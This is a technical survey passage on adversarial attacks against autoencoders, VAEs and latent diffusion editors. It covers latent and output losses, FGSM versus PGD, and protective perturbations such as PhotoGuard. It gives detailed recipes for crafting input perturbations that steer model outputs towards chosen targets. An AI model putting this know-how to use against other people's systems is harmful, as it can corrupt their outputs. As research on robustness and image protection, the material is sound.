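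The decoder also adds to the cost. An output attack has to run it forwards to obtain the reconstruction and backwards to obtain the gradient. Kos and colleagues timed the slow optimiser with each loss, using the same number of iterations, and report how many seconds it took to produce 1,000 attacked images:

| Attack | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | House numbers (SVHN) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 277 | 274 |
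| Output | 734 | 895 |
| Latent | 236 | 242 |

The output attack took three to four times as long as the latent attack. With FGSM, the attacker runs the decoder only once per image, so the difference rarely matters, but it does matter for iterated attacks on large models. Ramanaik and colleagues left the output attack out of their tests on two of their five autoencoders, NVAE and DiffAE, because decoding took too much computation.

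### The sign of the VAE loss

An attacker who builds the output attack from the VAE's training loss has to check its sign. Kos and colleagues print that loss as

L_VAE = −KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) + E[log p(x|z)].

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution for the image x, and p(z) is the standard bell curve. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In a VAE, it is the penalty on the encoder's distribution. The last term is the average log-probability that the decoder assigns to x. A better reconstruction or a smaller penalty raises L_VAE, so training has to maximise this "loss".

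For the attack, Kos and colleagues replace the reconstruction term with a comparison between x̂ and x̂_t, and list L_VAE among the losses that the attacker minimises. Minimising L_VAE as written would push the reconstruction away from the target. However, they also describe the last term as a cross-entropy, which has the opposite sign to a log-probability, and their attack did reach its targets on handwritten digits, so the mistake is probably in the notation and not in their program.

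Sun and colleagues print the same loss with both signs reversed and minimise it, which is consistent. The 2019 paper *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* writes the output attack with the signs of the training objective and then adds λ times the size of the perturbation. This sum is wrong in either direction, because minimising it makes the target image less probable and maximising it rewards a large perturbation.

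With FGSM, a wrong sign reverses the change to every pixel. An attacker can test for this by taking a very small step and checking that the distance between x̂ and x̂_t falls.

If the attacker keeps the penalty term, it pulls the latent vector towards zero regardless of the target, because its gradient with respect to the mean μ is μ itself. If we treat z as the mean in the worked example and ignore the variance, the penalty contributes (0.5, 0.25) to the gradient, and the output error, converted into latent terms, contributes (−0.5, 0.005). The two cancel in the first latent value, which is the one the attack most needs to raise. In a real VAE, the balance depends on the scale of the reconstruction error, which is often a sum over thousands of pixels and may be far larger than the penalty. An attacker who only cares about the output can drop the penalty.

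### Aiming at an average latent vector

The target latent vector does not have to come from a single image. Kos and colleagues also used the mean latent vector of m target images,

z_t = (encoder(x_t⁽¹⁾) + … + encoder(x_t⁽ᵐ⁾)) / m.

By averaging latent vectors, an attacker can choose a target with properties that no available image has. For example, someone who wants a 7 of medium thickness but has only thin and thick ones can average the latent vectors of both. For their tests, Kos and colleagues averaged all the training digits of each class to obtain what they call "ideal" digits.

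The gradient is still J_encᵀ(z − z_t), with the mean in place of a single latent vector. An attacker who instead minimised the average of the losses for all m images would get the same result, because

average of ½‖z − z_t⁽ʲ⁾‖² = ½‖z − z_t‖² + a constant,

where the constant measures how widely the m latent vectors are spread and does not depend on z. The sign step is therefore also identical.

The mean might not decode to a convincing image. If a class consists of two very different styles, such as 7s with and without a crossbar, the mean may fall in a gap between them. The penalty in a VAE makes such gaps less likely, and the attacker can check the mean by decoding it before starting the attack.

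### Random latent vectors

Kos and colleagues used the mean μ instead of the random draw z = μ + σξ for their main results. They also tested the attack with sampling. The reconstructions changed little on most examples, and the attack generally still succeeded.

To find a perturbation that works for most values of ξ, an attacker can minimise the average loss over many draws of ξ. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker should average the gradients before taking signs. For example, if a pixel's gradient entries over three draws are 0.1, 0.1 and −0.8, their mean is −0.2, so raising the pixel lowers the average loss. If the attacker took the signs first, two would be positive and one negative, and the attacker would lower the pixel instead.

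The latent attack does not need any draws, because the average has a formula. With the target's mean as z_t, the average of ½‖μ + σξ − z_t‖² is

½‖μ − z_t‖² + ½(σ₁² + … + σₙ²).

The first term is the loss computed without the noise. The second favors perturbations that narrow the encoder's distribution, so that more draws land near the target.

The output attack has no such formula in general. The attacker runs the encoder once to get μ and σ, decodes several draws, averages their losses, and backpropagates the average. Each draw requires one more forward and backward pass through the decoder.

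Too few draws can give many pixels the wrong sign. If a pixel's gradient entry is normally distributed across draws, with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a single draw gives the wrong sign 46 per cent of the time, and an average over 100 draws gives it 16 per cent of the time. FGSM moves the pixel by the full ε whether or not the sign is right. One entry this small matters little, but a picture may have thousands of them.

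Researchers have also used repeated draws to evaluate attacks. Tabacof and colleagues decoded each attacked image 100 times and reported the average distance to the target. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues ran 128 attacks for each setting and averaged the resulting distortions. These averages describe how well an attack does on a random draw, but they don't replace averaging the gradients inside the attack.

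### Distance between two distributions

Since a VAE's encoder returns a distribution for each image, an attacker can compare whole distributions instead of only their means. Tabacof and colleagues did this with the KL divergence. They found Euclidean distance sufficient for plain autoencoders, but for VAEs the KL divergence worked better and, in their view, had a sounder justification.

Let μ and σ be the encoder's outputs for the attacked image in one latent dimension, and μ_t and σ_t its outputs for the target image. The divergence from the attacked distribution to the target distribution is

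log(σ_t/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ_t)²)/(2σ_t²) − ½,

and the full loss is the sum over all latent dimensions. With μ_t = 0 and σ_t = 1, it becomes the penalty in the VAE's training loss. If σ and σ_t are both fixed at 1, only ½(μ − μ_t)² remains, which is the squared-error latent loss.

The gradient with respect to μ is (μ − μ_t)/σ_t², so the attack gives most weight to the dimensions in which the target's distribution is narrow. Suppose the mean is 0.5 away from the target in two dimensions, with σ_t = 0.1 in one and σ_t = 1 in the other. The gradient is 50 in the narrow dimension and 0.5 in the wide one, whereas squared error would give both dimensions the same gradient. Weighting the narrow dimension more is reasonable because a wide distribution means that the encoder places the target image only loosely in that dimension, so an exact match there should matter less to the decoder.

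The gradient also has a part that comes from σ. In each dimension it is σ/σ_t² − 1/σ, which is zero when the two widths agree. The complete gradient with respect to the pixels is

g = J_μᵀ((μ − μ_t)/σ_t²) + J_σᵀ(σ/σ_t² − 1/σ),

where J_μ and J_σ are the Jacobians of the encoder's two outputs and the divisions apply to each dimension separately. The sign step is again −ε sign(g), and the attack needs no random draws.

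Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues note that the KL divergence is not symmetric, so an attacker has to choose a direction. If σ = 0.1, σ_t = 0.2 and the means are 0.2 apart, the divergence from the attacked distribution to the target is 0.82, and the divergence the other way is 2.81. Reversing the direction also changes the weights, because it divides the squared gap between the means by σ² instead of σ_t². In one dimension, both divergences move the mean the same way, but across many dimensions the different weights can change the sign of the step at individual pixels. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) writes the attack from the attacked distribution to the target, as above, in both a penalty form and a budget form, and limits the perturbation by its Euclidean norm.

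The attacker can specify the target distribution directly instead of taking it from an image. *A Gray-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse* (2024) minimises the divergence to a Gaussian specified this way, and compares squared error with both directions of the divergence.

### An untargeted latent attack cannot start at the original

A natural approach to an untargeted attack is to drive the latent vector as far as possible from its original value, by maximising

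½‖encoder(x + δ) − encoder(x)‖².

At δ = 0 this distance is at its minimum, zero, and its gradient, J_encᵀ(z − z), is also zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original image unchanged, whatever the budget. Using the unsquared distance doesn't help, because it has a sharp point at zero and no gradient there, and a program may return zero or an invalid number.

The same problem appears in other settings that measure change from a starting point. In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) look for the small perturbation that most changes a classifier's output probabilities, without using a label. They explain that the linear approximation behind the sign step fails here because the divergence from the original output always has a zero gradient at the start. *Cosine-Distance Virtual Adversarial Training for Semi-Supervised Speaker-Discriminative Acoustic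 Embeddings* (2020) makes the same argument for vectors that represent a speaker's voice, which are closer to an autoencoder's latent vectors. For VAEs, *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (2022) proves a related result about the exact distributions over latent vectors that the model implies for the original and attacked images. The KL divergence between these distributions shrinks faster than the perturbation does, so it has no linear term.

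Near the original image, the loss is approximately ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of its second derivatives. For the half-squared latent distance, H is J_encᵀJ_enc. The gradient at a small displacement d is approximately Hd, which is generally not zero. Miyato and colleagues therefore evaluated the gradient at a random displacement of length one millionth and used its direction for the full-sized step. Repeating the calculation with the new direction gives a better estimate of the direction in which the output changes fastest, but one pass was enough on their benchmarks. They rescaled the gradient because they limited the Euclidean norm of the step. Under a maximum-norm limit, the attacker would use the signs of the gradient's entries instead.

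In the worked example with the linear encoder, the loss after the step depends on the starting point. A tiny displacement that raises all four pixels equally gives a gradient with signs (+, +, −, −), and adding ε times these signs produces a loss of 3.125ε². A tiny displacement with signs (+, −, +, −) gives a gradient with those same signs, and the step produces a loss of 3.625ε², the maximum for any perturbation within the budget. An attacker can try several random starts and keep the best result, though each start requires computing one extra gradient.

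Kos and colleagues had the opposite difficulty when they tried an untargeted latent attack with the slow optimiser. The latent distance can grow without bound, so the optimiser kept increasing it and usually failed to produce a reasonable adversarial example. Limiting the size of the perturbation prevents this, but there is still no gradient at the start.

If the attacker measures the change in the reconstruction instead of the latent vector, comparing x̂ with the original reconstruction, the distance and its gradient again begin at zero, so FGSM has no direction to step in. If the attacker instead compares x̂ with the original image x, held fixed, the gradient is J_encᵀJ_decᵀ(x̂ − x), which is usually not zero because autoencoders do not reproduce their inputs perfectly. FGSM can then take a step, which enlarges the errors the model was already making.

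Ramanaik and colleagues use a loss for untargeted attacks that multiplies the change in the reconstruction by the sum of the changes at the intermediate layers. When the gradient from the reconstruction shrinks as it passes back through ill-conditioned layers, the layers nearer the input still provide a gradient. This loss gave the strongest attacks on NVAE and DiffAE, the models with the most severely ill-conditioned layers, and did about as well as the best existing losses on two of the models with milder ill-conditioning. Both factors in the product are zero when the perturbation δ is zero, which makes the gradient zero too, so their algorithm starts with random noise much smaller than the perturbation budget.

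Random draws inside a VAE can hide the lack of a useful gradient at δ = 0. The maximum-damage attack in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* draws one latent vector for the attacked image and another for the original. Separate draws differ even when the images are identical, so the distance between them has a nonzero gradient at δ = 0. For the half-squared latent distance, the part of that gradient that comes from the means is noise that averages to zero. The average gradient is therefore J_σᵀσ, which only increases the encoder's variances. A sign step from that point would make the latent vector more random without moving its mean in any chosen direction.

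A targeted attack does not need a random start, because z and z_t differ from the outset.

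## What experiments on autoencoders found

Three papers from 2016 to 2018 tested targeted attacks on autoencoders. Only the one by Kos and colleagues tried FGSM, and it gives little detail about the results. The papers also measure success differently, so their figures are hard to compare without knowing what each measure counts.

### Judging a reconstruction

Kos and colleagues judge an attack with a classifier trained on latent vectors. Classifying the attacked image directly is not enough, because an attack can fool the classifier without producing the target reconstruction. They therefore run the attacked image through the autoencoder, encode the reconstruction again, and classify the new latent vector:

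attacked image → latent vector → reconstruction → new latent vector → label.

The extra loop improved the classifier's accuracy on attacked images by 60 per cent on average. The attack has two success rates, both calculated from the final labels and excluding originals that already belong to the target class. The first is the share of reconstructions whose label differs from the original's, and the second is the share whose label matches the target. Suppose an attacker tries to turn 100 digits into 0s, and the classifier reads 70 of the reconstructions as 0, 20 as some other wrong digit and 10 as the original digit. The first success rate is 90 per cent and the second is 70 per cent.

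An attack can change the class of reconstructions far more often than it produces the target class. When the classifier attack was used to turn handwritten 7s, 8s and 9s into 4s, every reconstruction changed class, but none became a 4. Most looked like 5s.

Both rates depend on the classifier's mistakes. In one test, a latent attack targeted a single randomly chosen 8. The rate ignoring the target was 100 per cent for eight of the nine original digits, but the rate counting the target was zero for all nine. A likely explanation is that the classifier did not recognise the reconstruction of that 8, in which case even a perfect attack would have scored zero on the second rate. When the attack targeted the mean latent vector of all the 8s instead, the classifier labelled between 12 and 100 per cent of the reconstructions as 8s, depending on the original digit.

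Classifier mistakes can also inflate the success rate measured without regard to the target. In the output attack on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, this rate for original 0s was between 29 and 34 per cent for every target digit. The narrow range suggests that the classifier misread many of these reconstructions regardless of the attack.

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues object that these rates need labelled data and measure only the class of the output, not its resemblance to the target image. Their alternative, the area under the distortion–distortion curve, needs no labels and no threshold for success. For each pair of original and target images, they attack with 51 values of the penalty constant and plot two quantities:

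- the Euclidean norm of the perturbation, on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the distance between the original and the target image;
- the distance from the reconstruction to the target image, on a scale where 1 is the distance before the attack and 0 is the distance that remains when the autoencoder reconstructs the target itself.

They join the points with straight lines and measure the area under the resulting curve. A small area means that modest perturbations bring the output close to the target, and an area near 1 means that the attack had almost no effect. For example, if the curve falls in a straight line from 1 and reaches zero at a distortion of 0.54, the area is 0.27.

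The area averages over all levels of distortion, although an attacker cares mainly about the small ones. Suppose a second autoencoder does not respond until the distortion reaches 0.3, and then produces the target exactly. Its area is 0.30, so it counts as slightly more resistant than the autoencoder with an area of 0.27. Yet at a distortion of 0.3, the attacker succeeds completely against the second autoencoder and covers only 56 per cent of the distance to the target against the first. The area is also based on Euclidean distance between pixels, which is a poor guide to what people notice. It depends on both the model and the attack, so a weak attack makes a model look resistant.

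### FGSM in the first tests

Kos and colleagues first evaluated FGSM and the slow optimiser, then continued with the optimiser because it "produces much better results". They give no numbers for this comparison and no table of targeted FGSM results, and the FGSM examples in their appendix are all untargeted.

One set of examples shows the output attack on 100 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. None of the VAE's reconstructions changed class, but two of the VAE-GAN's did, with a 6 becoming a 0 and a 9 becoming a 4. Kos and colleagues conclude that FGSM does not seem to be effective when combined with the VAE loss. They also show examples of FGSM with the classifier attack but do not count how many reconstructions changed class. As a control, they added random noise of the same magnitude to the digits, and the reconstructions did not change in any significant way.

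This is weak evidence about targeted FGSM, because an untargeted output attack only enlarges the model's existing errors. If the model tends to blur the edge of a 6, the attack produces a blurrier 6. The attack might have raised the loss considerably without changing the class of any digit. A targeted attack instead follows a gradient that points towards a specific image of something else.

The paper also does not state the budget ε for these examples. The optimised attacks on MNIST changed the pixels by a root-mean-square average of 0.105 to 0.131, on a scale from 0 to 1. A sign step without clipping changes every pixel by exactly ε, so its root-mean-square change is also ε. To match the optimised attacks' Euclidean distortion, FGSM would therefore need an ε of 0.105 to 0.131, or somewhat more where clipping cancels the change to pixels that are already black or white. Without the budget,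 readers cannot tell whether FGSM failed because it took only one step or because the step was too short.

### What the slow optimiser achieved

For their main MNIST results, Kos and colleagues ran Adam for 1,000 iterations per attack against the VAE-GAN. FGSM needs only one gradient per image. At the speeds listed in the previous section, computing it for 1,000 images would take roughly a quarter of a second with the latent loss and three-quarters of a second with the output loss.

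The table gives the mean Euclidean norm of the perturbation and the targeted success rate. The rates are averages over all 90 pairs of original and target digits. A range covers more than one kind of target, such as a single image or the mean of a class.

| Attack | MNIST distortion | MNIST success | SVHN distortion | SVHN success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 3.36 | 22% | 1.77 | no effective setting found |
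| Output | 3.68 | 76–84% | 2.36 | 3% |
| Latent | 2.96 | 76–78% | 2.80 | 51% |

On MNIST, the output and latent attacks succeeded about equally often, but the latent attack needed less distortion and took a third as long. On SVHN, the output attack almost always failed. Kos and colleagues also compared the reconstructions by eye, using an image of a 0 as the target. About 85 of 100 reconstructions from the latent attack were convincing 0s, compared with only about 5 of 100 from the output attack.

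Part of that gap may come from the settings. Both attacks used the penalty constant λ = 10, but the same λ has a different effect when the loss has different units. The latent attack produced 19 per cent more distortion than the output attack. A smaller λ would have let the output attack change the pictures more, but the paper does not report how well it would then have done. The difference in distortion probably does not explain the whole gap, because it is small compared with the difference in success.

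The latent attack's success on SVHN also varied with the target. Between 90 and 99 per cent of attacks succeeded when the target was a 5, depending on the original digit, but only 5 to 14 per cent did when it was an 8. Each target was a single randomly chosen image, so 8s may be hard to reach in general, or that image may have been a poor choice.

Some of the successful perturbations were also not slight. Kos and colleagues show 12 attacked house numbers, 11 of which produced a reconstruction of a 0. In two of the 12, the attacked image itself looked like a 0 to a person. Two others looked like either the original digit or a 0, depending on whether the viewer focused on the light or the dark areas. In the sender-receiver scenario, the sender might have noticed the changes to those four.

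The output attack did better on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. With λ = 0.75, it matched the target face more closely than the latent attack did with λ = 0.5, and with less distortion (a mean Euclidean norm of 8.98 against 9.78). The closeness of the matches is a visual judgement, because the faces have no natural classes and the paper therefore has no success rates for them. The result conflicts with the claim in the paper's summary that the latent attack consistently gave the best results.

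One of the MNIST tables is probably a mistake. It reports an output attack aimed at the mean image of each class, but its figures are identical to those for the latent attack aimed at single images, for all 90 pairs and both success rates. The text describes the match as expected because the attacks had the same targets and differed only in the loss. However, different losses should not give results that agree to the hundredth of a percentage point, and the caption specifies a different kind of target from the text. The paper's other three tables for the output attack on MNIST differ from those for the latent attack. One of them also uses the mean image of each class but reports a success rate of 88 to 100 per cent for 8s, where the suspect table has zero. The averages above exclude the suspect table.

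### A steady price for each improvement

Tabacof and colleagues had already found autoencoders much harder to attack than classifiers. They chose 25 random pairs of original and target images and ran a latent attack on each pair with 100 values of the penalty constant. Perturbations of the size that fools a classifier barely changed the reconstructions. Bringing a reconstruction very close to the target required heavily distorting the input. For some pairs, they could adjust the constant by hand so that the attacked image still resembled the original while the output approached the target.

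The distance to the target fell almost linearly as distortion increased, until the latent vector essentially matched the target's and the curve flattened. Tabacof and colleagues found no sudden drop, where a small extra change would turn one picture into another, in either VAEs or plain autoencoders, though they had hoped for one. VAEs seemed slightly more resistant than plain autoencoders, and both were much more resistant on MNIST than on SVHN.

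Tabacof and colleagues also found the near-linear trade-off in classifiers when they converted the probabilities back to raw scores (logits). The probability of the target label stayed near zero as the distortion grew, then jumped. They concluded that the last step of a classifier, which turns scores into probabilities, hides a gradual change and helps the attacker.

For example, suppose a classifier with two labels initially scores the target 6 below the correct label, and each unit of distortion closes the gap by 2. The target's probability is 0.2 per cent at the start, 12 per cent after two units, 50 per cent after three and 88 per cent after four. The scores change steadily, but the label flips just after three units. If an autoencoder's output moves towards the target just as steadily and needs six units to reach it, the output is only halfway there after three, and the receiver may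 see a blur or a mixture of two pictures.

This trade-off explains why a small budget achieves little against an autoencoder, but not why FGSM did worse than the optimiser. The optimiser faces the same trade-off, since the results of Tabacof and colleagues come from an optimiser. A linear trade-off does not imply that a method based on linearisation should do well, because each point on their curves comes from a separate optimisation. The best perturbation at one size need not be a scaled-up copy of the best perturbation at another, and FGSM can only scale up one pattern of signs.

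For the four-pixel latent attack in the previous section, the table compares the distance to the target latent vector after a sign step with the smallest distance that any perturbation within the budget can achieve.

| Budget ε | Smallest possible distance | Distance after the sign step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0.37 |

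The smallest possible distance to the target falls in almost a straight line, as in the experiments. The sign step stays close to this minimum at first, then overshoots the target and moves away from it. Overshooting is not a problem when attacking a classifier, because a target score that rises further than necessary still gives the target label, but an attack on an autoencoder has to bring the output close to the target and keep it there.

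Tabacof and colleagues found that a maximum-norm limit was too restrictive, which suggests another possible cause. FGSM works under the same kind of limit, so some of its weakness could come from the limit itself, and that part would also affect an attack with many steps. Separating the causes would require running FGSM and PGD with the same loss and the same ε, then repeating the comparison at larger values of ε. None of the three early papers does this.

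### Latent or output attack?

The early papers disagree about which loss works better. Tabacof and colleagues tried to attack the output directly and only made the reconstructions blurrier, so they turned to the latent vector. Kos and colleagues thought this failed attack sounded similar to their own output attack, which they found very successful, but noted that Tabacof and colleagues did not explain their exact setup in the 2016 paper.

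Tabacof and Valle tested the output attack again in 2018 with Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues, and this time it often worked. They used L-BFGS with pixel bounds to optimise attacks on 20 image pairs from each of MNIST, SVHN and CelebA. They attacked ordinary VAEs and DRAW, a recurrent VAE that builds an image over several steps and can use attention to focus on one part at a time. The table gives the area under the distortion–distortion curve, multiplied by 100, where a lower number means a more effective attack.

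| Model | Latent attack: MNIST | SVHN | CelebA | Output attack: MNIST | SVHN | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, fully connected | 27 | 19 | 31 | 35 | 19 | 27 |
| VAE, convolutional | 35 | 18 | 28 | 56 | 19 | 24 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 71 | 74 | 81 | 29 | 21 | 29 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, with attention | 91 | 96 | 97 | 69 | 34 | 40 |

Against the two ordinary VAEs, the latent attack worked better on MNIST, the output attack worked better on CelebA, and the two were almost equal on SVHN. Against DRAW with 16 steps, the output attack worked far better on all three datasets.

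The results for faces agree with those of Kos and colleagues, but the results for house numbers do not. The experiments differ in so many ways that no single cause stands out. Kos and colleagues attacked a VAE-GAN, compared latent vectors by Euclidean distance, adapted the VAE's training loss for the output attack, and measured success by counting classes. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues attacked models without a discriminator, compared latent distributions by KL divergence, used Euclidean distance for the output attack, and measured closeness in pixels. Their measure should favour the output attack, which minimises that same distance, so the latent attack's better result on MNIST is more convincing.

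The very high areas for DRAW may reflect a weak latent attack more than a robust model. An attacker could instead fade the original picture into the target picture. If the autoencoder reproduced each stage of the fade faithfully, the distance to the target would fall in a straight line from 1 to 0, giving an area of 50. The latent attack on DRAW with attention gave areas of 91 to 97, so it did much worse than the fade would under that assumption. Ramanaik and colleagues also warn that, in untargeted attacks on autoencoders, an optimiser that stalls at a poor perturbation can make a model seem more robust than it is.

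Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that recurrence and attention both made DRAW more resistant. Without attention, however, recurrence helped only against the latent attack. Under the output attack, going from one step to 16 changed the average area from 27 to 26 without attention, and from 37 to 47 with it. The 16-step DRAW with attention is harder to attack than either ordinary VAE, even when the attacker uses the better of the two attacks.

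No attack in these experiments reproduced the target well without immediately visible distortion of the input. All the attacks used slow optimisation, so the ranking of latent and output losses may not apply to FGSM. An optimiser can recompute the decoder's gradients as the latent vector moves, but a one-step output attack has only the gradients at the original image.

### Newer comparisons

These are old results on small models. The MNIST images have 784 pixels, the simplest encoders have a single hidden layer of 512 units, and the latent vectors range from 20 to 2,048 values. Kos and colleagues presented their work at an IEEE security workshop in May 2018, more than a year after they first posted it.

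*TriFusion-AE* (Neogi, 2025) directly compares FGSM, PGD and random Gaussian noise on an autoencoder that reconstructs LiDAR scans, which are sets of points measured by a vehicle's laser scanner, with values from −255 to 255. Both FGSM and PGD were untargeted and were designed to increase the squared error of the reconstruction. The table gives the baseline autoencoder's mean squared error, which was about 155 under the smallest perturbations. The perturbation size is the standard deviation for the noise and the budget ε for the attacks.

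| Size of perturbation | Random noise | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 156 | 154 | 155 |
| 10 | 278 | 379 | 172 |
| 20 | 626 | 276 | 213 |
| 40 | 1,953 | 272 | 346 |
| 60 | 4,081 | 3,710 | 549 |

The test was unfair to PGD, which appears much weaker than FGSM at ε = 60. Neogi used 40 steps of 0.01 at every budget, so together the steps could move an input value by at most 0.4. The attack as described also starts from a random point within the budget. That starting point probably caused most of the rise in error with ε, since the steps stayed the same. A common step size with a random start is 2ε/40, which at ε = 60 would be 3, or 300 times the step Neogi used.

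The FGSM results are also hard to trust. Noise with a standard deviation of 40 and a sign step with ε = 40 have about the same Euclidean norm, yet the noise increased the error far more. Of the sizes in the table, FGSM increased the error more than noise only at 10. Neogi notes that a larger ε does not necessarily make a stronger attack, and overshooting could explain the failures at large ε. But it cannot easily explain why FGSM had no visible effect at ε = 1, where the linearisation should be most accurate. The experiment therefore does not overturn the finding that one step is weak. It also does not test attacks with a chosen target.

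Much of the newer research concerns neural image codecs, which have an encoder and a decoder like the autoencoders above. The survey *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026) describes attacks that aim to damage the reconstruction, change the amount of data the codec has to transmit, or both. Damaging the reconstruction may be easier than substituting another image for it. *NIC-RobustBench* (2025), a toolkit for testing codecs, found that generative codecs were among the most vulnerable. It suggests this is because they encode the picture as a whole, so a small perturbation can shift the entire latent representation and affect the whole reconstruction. One of its measures compares the quality of the reconstruction with and without the attack and ignores how visible the perturbation is, so an attack could score well without producing any particular image.

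*Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) uses a much stricter test for targeted attacks on codecs, in which an attack succeeds only if the attacked image and the target image compress to exactly the same bits. The decoder then receives the same data in both cases, so no classifier or person has to judge the result. An attack fails if a single bit differs, even if nobody could tell the decoded pictures apart. The researchers compared their own method, MGD, with PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack on 256 by 256 pixel images, but did not test FGSM.

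## The sign step in current image-generation systems

Kos and colleagues attacked models that rebuild the picture they receive. Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, also have an encoder and a decoder, but a third network changes the latent vector between them. To edit a photograph, the model encodes it with a VAE and adds random noise to the latent vector. A denoising network then removes the noise over many steps, guided by a text prompt that describes the desired picture. The decoder turns the final latent vector into an image. To edit only part of a photograph, the model keeps the rest fixed during denoising.

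The latent attack applies to such a model unchanged. *MIRAGE* (2026) writes the editor as

f(x) = g(E(x)),

where E is the encoder and g is everything after it. An attacker who wants to move E(x + δ) towards a chosen latent vector needs only the gradient of E. The loss and the sign step are the same as for an autoencoder.

The person who computes the perturbation is now often the picture's owner, who adds it before publishing so that a model cannot edit or imitate the picture convincingly. Some of these small changes, called protective perturbations, are meant to spoil edits of a single photograph. Others are meant to spoil fine-tuning, in which somebody trains an existing model on a few pictures until it can reproduce a person's face or an artist's style. Sun and colleagues call the first kind an evasion attack and the second poisoning.

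### PhotoGuard

Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, introduced a method known as PhotoGuard. Its encoder attack solves

minimise ‖E(x + δ) − z_t‖² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where z_t can be the latent vector of a plain grey image. This is the latent attack in its budget form, without the factor of ½.

PhotoGuard minimises this loss with PGD, using a budget of 16/255, a step size of 2/255 and 200 steps. The first step from the original image is a targeted FGSM attack with a budget of 2/255. A pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the limit after eight steps, so the other 192 steps matter only for pixels whose gradients change sign.

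The printed algorithm adds up the sign steps in δ and clips δ to the budget, but then mistakenly subtracts δ from the already altered image instead of the original. If a pixel's gradient keeps its sign, the first four passes subtract 2, 4, 6 and 8 levels of the 8-bit scale, a total of 20, which exceeds the budget of 16. Subtracting δ from the original image fixes this.

Salman and colleagues also describe a diffusion attack, which minimises ‖f(x + δ) − x_t‖² for a target image x_t. It corresponds to the output attack on an autoencoder, with the whole denoising process between the encoder and the output. Backpropagating through every denoising step needed more memory than their 40-gigabyte graphics processor had, so they used only a few of the steps.

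They tested both attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with 60 edits, comparing edits of protected images with edits of the originals. The table gives two measures of the difference. Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the features that an image-recognition network finds in two sets of pictures, and a higher value means the protection changed the edits more. Structural similarity is 1 for identical pictures.

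| Perturbation | FID | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of the same intensity | 82.6 | 0.75 |
| Encoder attack | 130.6 | 0.58 |
| Diffusion attack | 167.6 | 0.50 |

Random noise hardly affected the edits, according to Salman and colleagues, yet its FID is 82.6, so the attacks should be judged against that figure rather than zero. Measured from that baseline, the diffusion attack had nearly twice the effect of the encoder attack. Edits also still followed the prompt under the encoder attack. Given a prompt for a wedding, the model produced two men in wedding suits, but with visible flaws.

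An owner who wants to spoil an edit has an easier task than the attacker in the sender-receiver scenario. Any obviously unrealistic result is enough, even if the edit does not turn into a grey image. The same latent attack can therefore protect an image even if it moves the latent only part of the way to its target.

### Is the encoder the weak part?

Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Toward Effective Protection Against Diffusion Based Mimicry Through Score Distillation* that protective perturbations work mainly by disturbing the encoder, even when their loss is defined on the denoiser. For PhotoGuard, Mist and AdvDM, they compared the largest change in the latent vector with the largest change in the pixels, after rescaling both. The latent change could be ten times as large.

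The large movement of the latent vector is unsurprising for PhotoGuard, because its loss rewards such movement. The result for AdvDM is more informative, because AdvDM maximises the denoiser's error in predicting the noise, with a gradient that reaches the pixels through both the denoiser and the encoder, and the latent vector still moved a long way. Edits of protected images also resembled the pictures that the decoder produced from the altered latent vectors without any denoising.

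Xue and colleagues then removed the encoder from the attack and applied PGD directly to the latent vector, with a budget of 0.5, nearly ten times their pixel budget. The denoiser still predicted the noise reasonably well. They also found that an attack on the denoiser's loss could leave out the denoiser's own derivatives. This halved the attack's time and memory use without weakening the protection, as one would expect if the useful part of the gradient came from the encoder.

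Steps in either direction spoiled the edits. Raising the denoiser's error made them chaotic, while lowering it made them blurry. Lowering the error also produced less conspicuous perturbations.

In a September 2025 test that addresses fine-tuning, *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, Yang, Cao and colleagues modified an existing protection method that alternates between updating the perturbation and fine-tuning a copy of the model. They moved its sign steps from the pixels to the latent vectors, so that the attack could not use the encoder's gradients. The attack ran for 20 rounds, each with five sign steps of 0.005 and three fine-tuning steps, and could change each latent value by at most 16/255.

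Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v2.1 on the altered latent vectors without decoding and re-encoding them. When they decoded the vectors for inspection, the pictures had changed in style, and the fine-tuned model generated similar pictures. The researchers conclude that PGD loses much of its effectiveness without the encoder's gradients. Training or freezing the model's text encoder made no significant difference.

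The only evidence for this conclusion is example pictures, without a measurement of how much effectiveness the attack lost. The budgets are also hard to compare, because a limit of 16/255 on latent values may allow much less disruption than the same limit on pixels. An attack through the encoder can move the latent vector several times as far as it moves the pixels. Xue and colleagues allowed a far larger latent change, which partly answers this objection, but they tested noise prediction, not fine-tuning.

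Yang and colleagues also attacked a diffusion model that works directly on pixels, without an encoder. They ran 150 steps of PGD on each of 200 images and measured the differences that the perturbations caused inside the denoiser. These differences grew in the middle of the denoiser's later half but shrank before the output, so the attack disturbed the network internally without changing its output much.

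*On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) compared attacks on different modules of an image-variation model based on Stable Diffusion v1.5, and found that attacking the denoiser's residual blocks did more damage than attacking the encoder. The FID was 206.3 for the residual blocks, 172.5 for the encoder and 171.3 for the denoiser's cross-attention layers, which bring in the prompt. The diffusion attack of Salman and colleagues also did more damage than their encoder attack.

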